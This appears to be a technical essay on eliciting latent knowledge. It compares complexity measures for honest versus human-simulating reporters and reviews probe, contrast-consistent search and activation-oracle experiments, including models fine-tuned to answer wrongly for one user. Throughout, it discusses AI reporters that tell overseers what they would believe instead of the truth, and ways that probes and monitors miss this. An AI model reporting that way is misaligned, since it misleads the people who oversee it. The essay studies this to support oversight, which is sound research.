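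Neural networks usually need fewer bits because many changes to their weights hardly affect the answers. Urdshals and colleagues replace *d*/2 with the learning coefficient, which measures how quickly the volume of nearly equivalent weight settings shrinks as less extra loss is allowed. With two parameters, the coefficient is 1 if both matter and 1/2 if one is redundant. A linear probe with a coefficient of 50 would need only about 660 bits at 10,000 questions, and it could easily save more bits than that in encoding the answers.

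Urdshals and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. For many checkpoints saved during training, they rounded the weights to fewer and fewer distinct values until the loss rose by 0.5. They also estimated each checkpoint's learning coefficient from how the loss changes near the trained weights. Over much of training, the number of distinct values a checkpoint needed rose almost linearly with its coefficient (*R*² = 0.98). The two methods are quite different, so their agreement is good evidence that both track something real about complexity. However, they warn that the coefficient estimates are sensitive to their settings and probably differ from the true values. They also measured whole language models, so the experiment doesn't show how the measure would rank two reporters.

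### Codes that don't fix the weights

A variational code avoids choosing a precision for each weight. The sender and receiver agree in advance on a probability distribution over weights, and the sender then specifies a narrower distribution around good values. The code length is the KL divergence, which measures how much the narrower distribution differs from the agreed one, plus the average loss of reporters drawn from the narrower distribution. Suppose the agreed distribution is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a weight's best value is 0. Encoding the weight takes 2.6 bits if it can vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 9.2 bits if it can vary by only 0.001. A weight that has no effect on the answers adds no bits.

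An online code sends the labels in blocks without describing the reporter. The sender trains the reporter on the labels already sent and uses it to predict the next block, which takes as many bits to send as the log loss on that block. Suppose there are 1,000 labels, and the first 100 take one bit each. The next 100 might then take 0.5 bits each, the next 200 might take 0.25, and the last 600 might take 0.1, for a total of 260 bits. The total is smaller for a property that is easier to learn from the activations.

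In 2020, Voita and Titov introduced description-length probing, which applies both codes to probes. It is a better measure than accuracy of how easily a probe can extract a property from a model's activations. But an online code gives a length for the labels, not for a particular reporter. The translator and the simulator give the same answers on clean training data, so a low total doesn't show which of them training has found.

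A variational code gives each reporter its own length, but both it and the learning coefficient count only the weights that affect the training answers. The tangled predictor tracks the diamond through 10,000 cues. If only 100 of these matter in the situations that humans can label, the weights that handle the other 9,900 can take any value. The measured length of the translator is then much lower, which makes it look more competitive with the simulator. But this is the length of a reporter that translates correctly only in the situations that humans can label. When a perfect screen covers the lens and the diamond's position depends on one of the other 9,900 cues, the reporter could give any answer.

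Pimentel and colleagues, also in 2020, proposed comparing probes by the whole frontier between accuracy and complexity rather than at one setting. In the earlier example with 0.1% wrong labels, the frontier contains a constant answer at 50% accuracy, a 10⁷-bit translator at 99.9% and a 10⁸-bit simulator at 100%. A developer who saw that the last 0.1% of accuracy required 90 million more bits would have good reason to suspect that the extra bits described the labellers. The developer couldn't see this from the result at a single value of λ. But the frontier doesn't provide this warning when the predictor is large. If the translator takes 10¹⁰ bits, the simulator is both shorter and more accurate, so the translator isn't on the frontier.

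### Description length given the predictor

A code could also let the reporter's description refer to the predictor's weights without counting them toward its length. This seems natural, since the reporter always runs alongside the predictor, and it shortens both reporters' descriptions. In the table of probes, for example, two stored sentences replaced 4,096 weights.

Reporters that start from a trained model may need very little additional information. Urdshals and colleagues cite a finding by Aghajanyan and colleagues that adjusting 200 parameters was enough to fine-tune RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million parameters, to 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on one task. At 16 bits each, those 200 parameters take 3,200 bits, plus a short description of how to choose the directions in which to adjust the weights.

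The simulator probably gains more than the translator from a code that lets the reporter reuse parts of the predictor, because the simulator can reuse the predictor's model of people, as the mimicry head did in Christiano's two-head illustration. The crossover had already happened in that illustration, even though the honest head was tiny. A translator could in principle also use the predictor's model of people to look up what they mean by "diamond", but it would then have to find the matching structure elsewhere in the predictor, which might need a long search.

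Developers can apply this measure by accident if they stop training early. When training starts from small random weights, stopping early tends to keep the weight norm low, somewhat like weight decay. But if the reporter starts as a copy of the predictor, stopping early keeps it close to the predictor. The developers would then favour the reporter that takes the fewest training steps to reach from a network that can already predict what people say. Christiano and colleagues say developers would need to work hard to avoid this kind of bias, and that they don't want the reporter to learn quickly by sharing parameters with the predictor. For the same reason, they expect a reporter may need a lot of data.

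### Circuit size and running time

Circuit size counts the elementary logic gates needed to compute an answer. It differs from description length because a loop that runs a million times takes a few lines of code but a million copies of the same gates. The two measures can therefore rank two reporters in opposite orders.

Take the human's net of 250,000 nodes with 32 probabilities each. Suppose the simulator updates every node 100 times and uses 100 gates per probability for each update. It then needs 8 × 10¹⁰ gates, as well as 10⁸ bits of description. Suppose the translator uses 10 gates for each of the predictor's nodes that it examines, and consider three predictors:

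| Predictor | Translator's bits | Shorter reporter | Translator's gates | Smaller circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million nodes, two for each human concept | 10⁷ | Translator | 5 × 10⁶ | Translator |
| 10¹² points in space, which one short loop searches | About 10⁷ | Translator | 10¹³ | Simulator |
| A tangle with 10,000 separate cues for each concept | 10¹¹ | Simulator | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ | Translator |

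A larger predictor puts the translator at a disadvantage only when developers measure complexity by counting gates. Tangled concepts put it at a disadvantage under both measures, but with these numbers the translator has the smaller circuit until each concept needs 32,000 cues, whereas it loses on description length at about 10. Circuit size therefore looks like the better measure for tangled predictors, but the numbers are invented, and with enough cues per concept the translator would lose on both measures.

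A stronger reason for counting computation is that the amount the human simulator uses may not stay fixed. Inference in a realistic model of the world can be arbitrarily hard, with decrypting a message without the key as an extreme case. A simulator that does its best at such problems gives better answers when it uses more computation. The translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done, and this advantage may grow as the predictor improves. If so, the human simulator's complexity rises with the predictor's, and the standard counterexample no longer applies.

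Christiano and colleagues treat penalizing running time as a separate strategy from penalizing complexity. Their counterexample is that the training questions may not require hard inference. The translator probably couldn't decode an encrypted message either, so a question about one gives neither reporter an advantage. If the simulator could answer every training question after a single update of each node, it would need 8 × 10⁸ gates, and a running-time penalty would favor it over the tangled translator, which needs 2.5 × 10¹⁰. The developers would need questions that people can label with confidence but that a simulator can answer only with a lot of computation. Translation would also have to save more time than any other change to the simulator, such as storing the answers to common inferences. Christiano and colleagues think this counterexample leaves much more hope than the counterexamples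 to their earlier strategies, and they can't rule out that a clever dataset would work.

Counting gates also helps when the predictor has few rules, the case in which penalizing predictor and reporter together failed. The rules of the Game of Life take a few hundred bits, but a circuit has to repeat them for every cell at every step. Simulating a million cells for 1,000 steps takes 5 × 10¹⁰ gates if each cell needs 50 gates per step. A translator that constrains this computation could therefore greatly reduce the penalty. As with bits, a human simulator that checked the predictor against a stored copy would add at least one gate for each gate it checked, so it would lower the total penalty only if it could verify the result of a long computation without checking the steps.

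### Charging for what the reporter reads

Developers could limit the reporter's access to the predictor instead of measuring the reporter's complexity. The simulator needs the footage, while the translator needs the intermediate results the predictor used to predict the footage. Several 2022 contest entries tried to exploit this difference by penalizing a reporter for each activation it uses. ARC gives separate counterexamples depending on who picks the activations.

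If the reporter chooses which activations to read as it goes along, it can sometimes learn what a person will believe before it learns what is true. Christiano and colleagues describe a robber who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the reporter reads the activations about the tampering, it can tell that people will think the diamond is safe, but it has to read further to find out whether it is. A penalty on the number of activations read therefore rewards the reporter for stopping early and saying the diamond is safe.

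If the developers let the reporter read only a small, fixed set of activations for each question, those activations may not contain the information an honest reporter needs. ARC's example is a predictor that keeps a list of claims about the world in some internal language. Where it records the diamond's location could depend on which other facts it happened to detect first.

A third option is to give many reporters different random subsets of the activations, in the hope that some subsets allow translation but not simulation. Suppose the translator needs 20 particular activations, the simulator needs five others, and each subset keeps 90% of all activations. About 12% of the subsets then allow translation, and 41% of those leave out something the simulator needs, so about one subset in 20 allows only translation. ARC's counterexample is a translator that needs many more activations than the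 simulator, which is the same crossover as before but measured in activations instead of bits. If the translator needs 10,000 activations and the simulator still needs five, each subset has to keep about 99.97% of activations for 5% of the subsets to allow translation. Only about one in 670 of the subsets that allow translation excludes simulation, which is about one in 13,000 of all subsets.

Other entries proposed compressing the predictor's state before the reporter sees it. A second network, the compressor, turns the state into a short code with just enough information to answer a chosen set of questions. The developers penalize the code for its length, or for allowing a third network to reconstruct the footage. They hope a reporter working from the code won't have enough information about the footage to simulate a human.

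In ARC's counterexample, the compressor simulates the human, rather than the reporter doing so. The compressor can work out what a person would believe about every question in the set and store only those beliefs in the shortest possible code. Nobody can reconstruct more of the footage from this code than from the answers themselves, and the reporter that reads it repeats all the human's mistakes. ARC argues that this code is much shorter than one that keeps the information needed for direct translation, because it discards everything that means nothing to people. For example, the diamond's exact coordinates might take 30 bits, while a choice between the human's three categories for its location takes fewer than two.

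An honest compressor could match this by translating first and storing only the category. The two codes would then be equally long, so the penalty on their length would not favor the honest compressor over the dishonest one. Developers would have to add a penalty on the compressor's own complexity, which would favor the simulator whenever translation is more complex than simulation.

ARC isn't sure the dishonest compressor is feasible. The simplest way to build the optimal code is to list every possible world and work out how likely a person would consider each one, which would take far too long. Faster approximations exist in some settings, but ARC treats their availability as an additional pessimistic assumption, which is why it awarded prizes to these proposals. It expects that in practice the best compressor would translate directly in some places and imitate people in others.

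## Whether honest translation gets more complex in real models

The crossover happens only if the direct translator's description gets longer as the predictor grows. Christiano and colleagues used invented predictors to argue that it does, but researchers can also study real language models of different sizes. A language model is a predictor whose observations are text, and a probe that uses the model's activations to classify statements as true or false is a narrow reporter. If translation gets more complex as models grow, a probe of a given form should become less accurate or need more labelled examples.

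### Models that give Bob the wrong answer

A good test needs a model whose activations contain the right answer when its output is wrong. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built 96 such models by fine-tuning eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions. They trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. For example, Bob counts a sum as right if its first digit is one too high, and a city as in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich.

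They then trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. The correct answer matches the answer the model is about to give in Alice's prompts and differs from it only in Bob's, so a probe can fit the training labels by tracking either one.

They scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The floor was the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling was the score of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, they trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The floor was 0.53, the ceiling was 0.87, and the best probe reached 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap.

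All seven probes were linear, and each read one layer. Four used contrast pairs, which are two copies of a question, each ending in a different possible answer. The table gives the share of the gap that each probe recovered on Bob's hard questions.

| Probe | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 68% | – |
| Difference between the average "true" and "false" activations | 69% | – |
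| The same difference, adjusted for how activations vary together | 60% | – |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 75% | – |
| Difference in averages on contrast pairs | 72% | – |
| Contrast-consistent search (no labels) | 54% | 15% |
| Main direction of variation between contrast pairs (no labels) | 54% | 36% |

Probes on early layers found little. Probes on middle layers usually kept reporting the correct answer in Bob's prompts, but probes on later layers sometimes switched to whatever the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe had at least 95% of the best layer's advantage over chance. If the best layer had an AUROC of 0.90, they would choose the first layer to reach 0.88.

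The share recovered also rose with the capability of the original model, whereas it should have fallen if honest translation became more complex in more capable models. But the dishonest reporter in this experiment repeats the model's output, so it isn't a human simulator. A probe that imitated Bob would have failed in training, because Alice's labels contain none of his mistakes. Mallen and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, training probes on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts, and those probes didn't follow the model's output in Alice's prompts either. A linear probe can apparently learn an evaluator's mistakes about as readily as the truth, so using a small probe probably won't protect developers whose labels are wrong.

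The fine-tuning method may also have helped the probes. Mallen and colleagues mostly used LoRA, which keeps the original weights and adds a small adjustment to them. When they let fine-tuning change every weight, the best probe's share on Bob's hard questions fell from 76% to 69% (without the largest model, which they left out to save money). A predictor that learned to give misleading answers throughout its training could be harder to read than one that learned to mislead Bob only at the end.

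They also tried a method that needs no translation. They recorded the outputs of the probes on every layer for Alice's easy questions, fitted a normal distribution to them, and flagged any prompt whose outputs lay far from it. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. Developers can use the method to identify answers they should distrust, but not to find the correct ones.

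### Looking for truth without labels

Contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, tries to avoid human labels altogether. It uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. For each contrast pair, a linear probe gives a probability *p*₊ to the "yes" version and *p*₋ to the "no" version. Training then minimizes the average of

(*p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1)² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)²

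The squared sum is zero when the probabilities add to 1. The other term penalizes a probe that always answers 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

This looked like a promising way around labelling errors, but Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary features satisfy the same consistency condition. A probe can track any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a robber. Suppose the probe gives 1 to the "yes" version and 0 to the "no" version when the question mentions a robber, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms are then zero on every pair, although the probe doesn't indicate whether any statement is true.

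The condition excludes incoherent reporters, but a human simulator is coherent, so it also passes. Someone who believes the diamond is safe gives a high probability to "the diamond is safe" and a low one to its negation, even if a screen covers the camera.

Many probes reach a low loss, so the choice between them depends on which features a linear probe can find easily. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, the unsupervised methods they tried often produced a classifier for a prominent feature of the activations other than knowledge. They expect future unsupervised methods to have the same problem, for example when a model represents both its own knowledge and that of a character it is simulating. This is a problem for the complexity penalty too, because a simple reporter can usually read a prominent feature.

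Contrast-consistent search also doesn't determine which end of its scale means "true", so developers need a few labels to decide. Mallen and colleagues cite Fabien Roger's finding that some linear probes with random weights could score well after this step alone. They therefore compared their own probes with random ones.

Their results gave little reason to prefer the unsupervised methods. These methods got worse when trained on every question, including those that people would struggle to label, even though being able to use such questions was supposed to be an advantage of not needing labels. The unsupervised methods were also sensitive to wording. On Mistral 7B, contrast-consistent search recovered 67% of the gap when every question had the same format and none when the questions came in ten or more formats. Logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%.

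The one advantage of contrast-consistent search was that its probes rarely switched to following the model's output, so their accuracy on Alice's easy questions was a good guide to their accuracy on Bob's hard ones. Mallen and colleagues suggest combining this tendency with labelled training, which seems better than replacing the labels.

### Larger models, similar probes

The most extensive evidence on scale comes from safety monitoring, where companies use probes to detect harmful requests with little compute. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on 20 models from five families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using between 32 and a million labels per model. One of their six tasks was to tell true statements from false ones that differ only in the answer, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence with "United States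 Marine Corps".

They define a probe's error as 1 minus its AUROC. On the truth task, the error with a million labels fell steadily with size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion. The fitted curve is

*E*(*N*) = 0.15 × *N*^(−0.22)

where *N* is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of the model multiplies the error by 0.86. The error fell with size in every family and on every task, though at different rates. On the truth task, a doubling multiplied the error by 0.76 in the Qwen3.5 family and by only 0.93 in the Ministral-3 family.

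Probes on larger models also needed fewer labels. The error starts at 0.5 with no labels and falls towards the value in the formula. To get halfway to that value, the probe on the smallest Qwen2.5 model needed 8,200 labels and the probe on the largest needed 240. Across all the sizes, the number of labels needed fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*N*.

The fall in the number of labels a probe needs to get halfway to its final error is better evidence about translation than the fall in error, because the error depends on what the model knows as well as on how easily a probe can read it. Suppose a small model can distinguish 80% of the true statements from the false ones and its probe reads all of that knowledge, while a large model can distinguish 99% and its probe reads only 95% of that knowledge. The large model's probe is more accurate, but translation has become harder. The number of labels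 is less affected by this problem because it measures how quickly a probe learns whatever it is going to learn. It also resembles description-length probing.

The probes grew far more slowly than the models. Wu and Wei's smaller probe has one weight for each activation in a layer, or 3,584 weights for a model with 7 billion parameters. At 16 bits per weight, that is 57,344 bits. At a fixed depth, a language model's parameter count grows roughly with the square of the number of activations per layer, so the probe grows roughly with the square root of the model's size. If this pattern continued, the probe would reach 10⁸ bits, the length of the full human simulator in the earlier examples, on a model with about 2 × 10¹⁶ parameters. But it would reach 10⁵ bits, the earlier figure for a simulator that answers one question, at about 21 billion parameters. Counting weights overstates the probe's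 true description length, so the probe would actually match the shorter simulator only on a larger model. Even so, the comparison depends heavily on the simulator's length.

Wu and Wei's larger probe reads every layer at every token, and has 100,352 weights on the same model. For a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, the smaller probe had the lower error below about 9,100 labels, and the larger probe did above that. With a million labels, trends fitted on smaller models predict an error of 0.077 for the smaller probe and 0.065 for the larger one. The larger probe has dozens of times as many weights but lowers the predicted error by about 0.012, so a single weighted sum could find most of what these probes found.

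Probe accuracy does not always improve with model size. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) used probes to recover a pairing set up in the prompt. In the Pythia family, accuracy was close to chance at 160 million and 410 million parameters, and between 0.65 and 0.71 at every size from 1 billion up, with no clear trend above 1 billion.

These trends cover models up to 72 billion parameters, so they don't rule out a reversal at larger sizes. Wu and Wei tested their laws by predicting the error of the next larger model in a family, and 72% of their predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error. Extending the Qwen2.5 curve to 7.2 trillion parameters gives an error of about 0.02, but the largest model they measured is a hundredth of that size.

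### Concepts that a linear probe cannot read

A linear probe can fail on a concept that has a very short translation. The translator in the earlier example detected a diamond by testing whether two of the predictor's nodes were equal. Let the nodes *a* and *b* each be 0 or 1, and let a linear probe output yes, meaning "diamond", when *ua* + *wb* is at least some threshold *t*. To match the equality test, it must output yes at (0, 0), so *t* is at most 0. It must output no at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so *u* and *w* are both below *t*, and their sum is below 2*t*, which is at most *t*. The probe therefore outputs no at (1, 1), where it should output yes.

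A hidden layer of two ReLU units solves the problem by computing |*a* − *b*|. This adds very little to the description, which is still mostly the 40 bits that name the two nodes. If linear probes stopped working on a larger model, developers could easily conclude that translation had become complex when it had only stopped being linear.

Mallen and colleagues used only linear probes, and Wu and Wei's larger probe has exactly 28 times the weights of the smaller one, so it can't have a hidden layer either. Their results show that a weighted sum is enough for many concepts in current models, but not how long the translation is for the concepts on which a weighted sum fails. To measure that length, developers would have to train probes with hidden layers of several sizes on each model, using enough labels that the larger probes don't do worse merely because they are harder to train, and record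 the smallest probe that works.

### Reading a property or learning it

A larger probe may also compute the property itself instead of reading it from the model. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed detecting this with control tasks, which assign each word an arbitrary label. The model can't have represented these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have learned them itself.

For example, suppose a probe uses a model's activations to predict whether a sentence is about a city in the northern hemisphere. The control task could label each of 1,000 cities by coin toss and test the probe on new sentences about the same cities. If the probe scores 97% on hemispheres and 55% on the coin-toss labels, it probably depends on something in the model that represents hemispheres. If it scores 97% and 95%, it can memorize a list of cities, so its accuracy on hemispheres is weak evidence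 about the model. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity.

Small probes can memorize too. A linear probe on 4,096 activations can fit any labels on 4,097 examples, unless the examples' activations have some special arrangement. Mallen and colleagues trained on 4,000 examples, so a perfect training score would be uninformative for a model of that width. They tested on separate examples, and in contexts where the model's output had changed, so memorization is an unlikely explanation of their results.

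Control tasks rely on honest reading being simple, so they suit a small probe better than the long translator in the crossover argument. A translator with 10⁹ bits could also memorize a billion coin tosses, so its selectivity would be low even if it translated perfectly. Beyond the crossover, developers who rejected reporters with low selectivity would reject the honest one. The tests that remain useful for large reporters use facts that the reporter could have learned only from the predictor.

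### Reporters as large as the predictor

Since late 2025, several groups have trained whole language models as reporters. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned a model to take another model's activations and a question in ordinary language as input, and to answer the question. They trained it on about a million examples, including questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the words before or after the point the activations came from.

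An oracle like this is more than large enough to contain a human simulator. A model with 8 billion parameters takes about 1.3 × 10¹¹ bits to store at 16 bits each, over a thousand times the length of the simulator in the earlier examples. The oracle also starts as a copy of the model it reads, so it already contains information about how people write and what they believe. Christiano and colleagues wanted to prevent the reporter from reusing this kind of knowledge.

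The strongest evidence that oracles read activations comes from secrets that appear nowhere in the input. Karvonen and colleagues used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. They also fine-tuned models on invented people's tastes and gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. Oracles for the open models answered about 14% of questions about these people correctly, against about 5% for a model without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These oracles had not been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model, so at least some of the information must have come from the activations. They were also wrong most of the time, and Karvonen and colleagues say the oracle often guesses because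 they didn't train it to express uncertainty.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested an earlier decoder of the same type. They asked it for facts such as a country's currency, and compared it with an ordinary copy of the model that saw only the original text. Both averaged 64% on a Llama model, while on a Ministral model the ordinary copy scored 68% and the decoder 61%. They also trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations. Answers based on the reconstructed text were about as accurate as the decoder's on most tasks.

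A decoder that reconstructs the text and then works out an answer behaves like the human simulator, except that it applies a language model's inference rather than a human's. Researchers call this problem text inversion. Training on questions that the text alone can answer does not favor any other strategy over this one.

Li and colleagues used invented people to find out whose knowledge the decoder was using. The table gives the decoder's average accuracy over six questions, such as a person's country and favourite food.

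| What the model under study had learned | What the decoder had learned | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Invented people whose tastes fit their names | Nothing about them | 33% |
| The same people with their tastes shuffled | Nothing about them | 4% |
| Invented people with invented foods, countries and sports | Nothing about them | 0% |
| A larger set of wholly invented people | The same facts | 24% |
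| Nothing about those people | The same facts | 27% |

The last two rows are the most damaging, because the decoder was as accurate when the model under study knew none of the facts as when it knew them. The larger set had at most ten possible answers to each question, so guessing alone would score at least 10%. Still, the decoder should have had nothing to report in the last row, and it answered from its own memory. A linear probe on the activations averaged 25% on the same questions, about the same as the decoder trained on the facts.

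Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested Karvonen and colleagues' oracles. They gave a model puzzles that were either complete or missing a key fact, and took activations from neutral phrases such as "No, because it's a". In one condition, they gave the model an incomplete puzzle but inserted the exact words it had written for the complete one. An oracle that read the model's state should have answered differently in the two cases. When asked whether information was missing, the oracle gave the same answer in both cases for 53 of the 54 phrases. It may have ignored the activations, or the activations may not have reflected the missing fact. A simple probe on the same phrases would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

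They did train such a probe to detect when the model had changed its answer to please the user. Its AUROC was 0.77, while the oracle's was at most 0.60. However, they scored the probe on its own training data, so it may have memorized the examples, a problem that control tasks are designed to detect.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, argue that such tests underrate oracles, because oracles based on the Qwen models tend to answer "No" whatever the question. On one task, an oracle was right only 50% of the time, but its relative confidence in "Yes" and "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83. This is a fair point about accuracy, but it doesn't explain Jakkli and colleagues' figure of 0.60, which is already an AUROC.

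Bauer and colleagues also tried to keep text inversion from working. They had another model split a chain of reasoning in two and write questions about the later part that the earlier text would not answer, although the activations might. The oracle therefore trained on cases in which relying on the visible text would tend to give a wrong answer. The later reasoning supplies the labels for these cases, but the vault's owners have no such data because nothing they can see ever reveals the theft. The new questions gave the largest single improvement, but the oracles still frequently gave made-up answers. Oracles trained specifically for a set of narrow tasks never did better than simple linear probes.

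That result matters for the crossover because, if honest answers in current models required long translations, a reporter with billions of parameters should beat a probe with a few thousand weights. So far it has not done so on tasks where researchers could check both. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a larger reporter is harder to train, and the oracle may have learned to guess even though a better translation existed.

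Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, give their decoder a different objective. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and a second, truncated copy has to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. A decoder that guessed would be penalized whenever its guess led to a poor reconstruction. Their descriptions recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. In one test, they edited the description of a model's plan to end a poem with "rabbit", changing the rabbit to a mouse. They then used the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited descriptions to alter the model's activations. When the alteration was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and about half of the attempts succeeded.

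This is good evidence that the descriptions carry information from the activations. But a description can support a good reconstruction and still contain false details. For example, if a text is about a dynasty, the decoder might name a king whom the text never mentions. The objective also doesn't reward true statements about the world. A description of what a person would believe about the vault could score as well as a true one if the second model could work out the rest from it.

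Training an oracle on a suspect model may cause problems. Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs on an ordinary model and then applied it to fine-tuned versions, but developers won't always have an earlier model that they trust. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports blind spots for particular concepts in oracles trained on fine-tuned models. The vault has only one predictor, so its reporter would have to be trained on the suspect model itself.

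### Models of human writing and labels that people can check

The language models in these experiments learned from text that people wrote. Tracking the things people write about helps a model predict that text, so concepts such as countries, armies and diamonds are likely to have fairly direct representations. Making such a model larger may bring its concepts closer to those of the writers. The predictor in the counterexample learns its own way to forecast camera footage, and nothing pushes its concepts towards human ones. Wu and Wei's trends are therefore evidence against the claim that translating ordinary concepts from current language models is already very complex, but they are much weaker evidence about a predictor that invents its own concepts.

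The labels are a separate limitation. The statements in Wu and Wei's truth task come from Wikidata, so a probe that reads "people have recorded this" would fit the labels at least as well as one that reads "this is true". If Wikidata were wrong about one fact in 1,000, the two probes would disagree on about 36 of the 36,000 test examples, and the experimenters would mark the honest probe wrong on all of them. This would favor the other probe, but by far too little to see beside an error of 0.056.

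Both probes could also be the same size, because a linear probe can act as a human simulator when the model already represents what people believe. Falling error and shorter probes in larger models would then help the human simulator too. Mallen and colleagues' experiment separates the truth from the model's output but not from human belief, because people know the truth in that case.

A more direct test would use a predictor that had never seen human descriptions. For example, researchers could train models of increasing size to forecast cell counts in the Game of Life, and measure how long a probe must be to locate gliders. Because they would know the state of every cell, they could train the probe on cases that a person watching the counts would get right, then test it on clumps that produce the same counts as a glider. Benchmarks for measurement tampering also withhold the true outcome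 in this way. If the shortest honest probe grew faster than the simulator as the models got larger, that would support the crossover argument in a trained network. If it stayed short, that would reassure developers only about predictors of sizes and kinds similar to those tested.

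## Whether simulating the human stays cheap

In the crossover argument, the human simulator's length stays fixed while the predictor grows. But developers could get labels from people who understand more and more about the vault, and a reporter that imitated those people might need a longer description.

### Operators who set traps

Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person run the vault, try to fool the people watching the footage, and then label what happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of vulnerabilities 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, sees no sign of them, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that imitates the observer now disagrees with the operator's label, while the direct translator agrees with it as long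 as the predictor has worked out what the operator did. This breaks the crossover argument's premise that the two reporters have the same question loss.

A more thorough simulator ties with the direct translator again. It uses the same human net but checks all hundred vulnerabilities, so it finds number 9. Exact inference in the human's net is infeasible, so Christiano and colleagues assume only that this simulator does the best inference it can. They argue that this is enough for a tie. If the predictor correctly predicted that the footage would look normal, it must have identified the vulnerability, so this simulator can identify it too. If the predictor did not identify the vulnerability, the direct translator also gets the question wrong.

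The simulator still fails when a plan exploits something missing from the human net, such as an unknown fact about transistors that lets harmless-looking actions corrupt the computer's memory. But a human operator could find such a plan only by accident and would be as surprised as anyone watching, so the operator's labels can't reveal the failure.

The extra inference requires much more computation but barely lengthens the simulator's description. In the earlier gate-counting example, a simulator that updated every node 100 times needed 8 × 10¹⁰ gates. With a billion updates it would need 8 × 10¹⁷, but only one number in its program would change, taking about 30 bits to write instead of 7. The description might even get shorter, because a simulator of an ordinary observer has to specify which vulnerabilities people tend to think of, while the thorough one tries them all.

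Christiano's idealized human, who applies the rules of probability without error, is the limiting case. In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, he hoped that careful labelling would lead training to something like this human instead of a real person's approximation. So unless developers penalize running time, operators' labels do little to weaken the premise that the simulator's length is fixed.

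### People with AI assistants

Developers can lengthen the simulator's description only by changing what people know. Christiano and colleagues imagine AI assistants that help people learn, and they use "doing science" for any ordinary way of improving one's model of the world, from reading books to running experiments. They generously assume that the assistants are honest. An operator who has learned new physics can then set traps that no amount of inference in the old human net would uncover, so a simulator has to contain the new physics to match the operator's labels.

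Their counterexample is that gradient descent may acquire some knowledge with fewer resources than science needs. For example, training a model to explain why a protein folds as it does could take far more resources than training one only to predict the fold. The builder has only slightly more resources than it takes to train the predictor, so the predictor may know things that people could not learn with those resources. A reporter that does its best inference in the best Bayes net people can reach would then pass every test in training but miss a theft that depended on knowledge missing from that net. Christiano and colleagues grant that groups of people might be able to learn anything that gradient descent can, but nobody has shown this.

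In the online discussion of their report, a reader objected that this simulator doesn't have a fixed size. It imitates people who have learned as much as the computing budget allows, and a larger predictor comes with a larger budget for assistants. The reader asked why the report considered rising costs for running time but not for complexity. One of the report's writers agreed that something similar applies to both and gave two reasons for stressing running time:

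- Developers could plausibly keep producing harder inference problems, but there may be a fixed limit to the complexity of the best understanding that people can reach by doing science.
- The assistants would probably share parameters with the predictor, because training separate ones would cost a lot. They might then add little complexity that the predictor didn't already contain.

The writer didn't consider these differences fundamental and held no strong view about them.

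If both reporters get longer, the outcome depends on which grows faster. Suppose the translator takes 1% of the predictor's *N* bits and a simulator of unaided people takes 10⁸ bits. The table shows the effect of adding different amounts of new human knowledge to the simulator.

| New knowledge in the simulator (bits) | Simulator at *N* = 10¹⁰ | Simulator at *N* = 10¹² | Simulator at *N* = 10¹⁴ | Crossover |
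|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁸ | 10⁸ | 10⁸ | 10¹⁰ |
| 1,000 × square root of *N* | 2 × 10⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 1.01 × 10¹⁰ | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 2% of *N*, up to a ceiling of 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁸ | 1.01 × 10¹⁰ | 1.01 × 10¹⁰ | About 10¹² |
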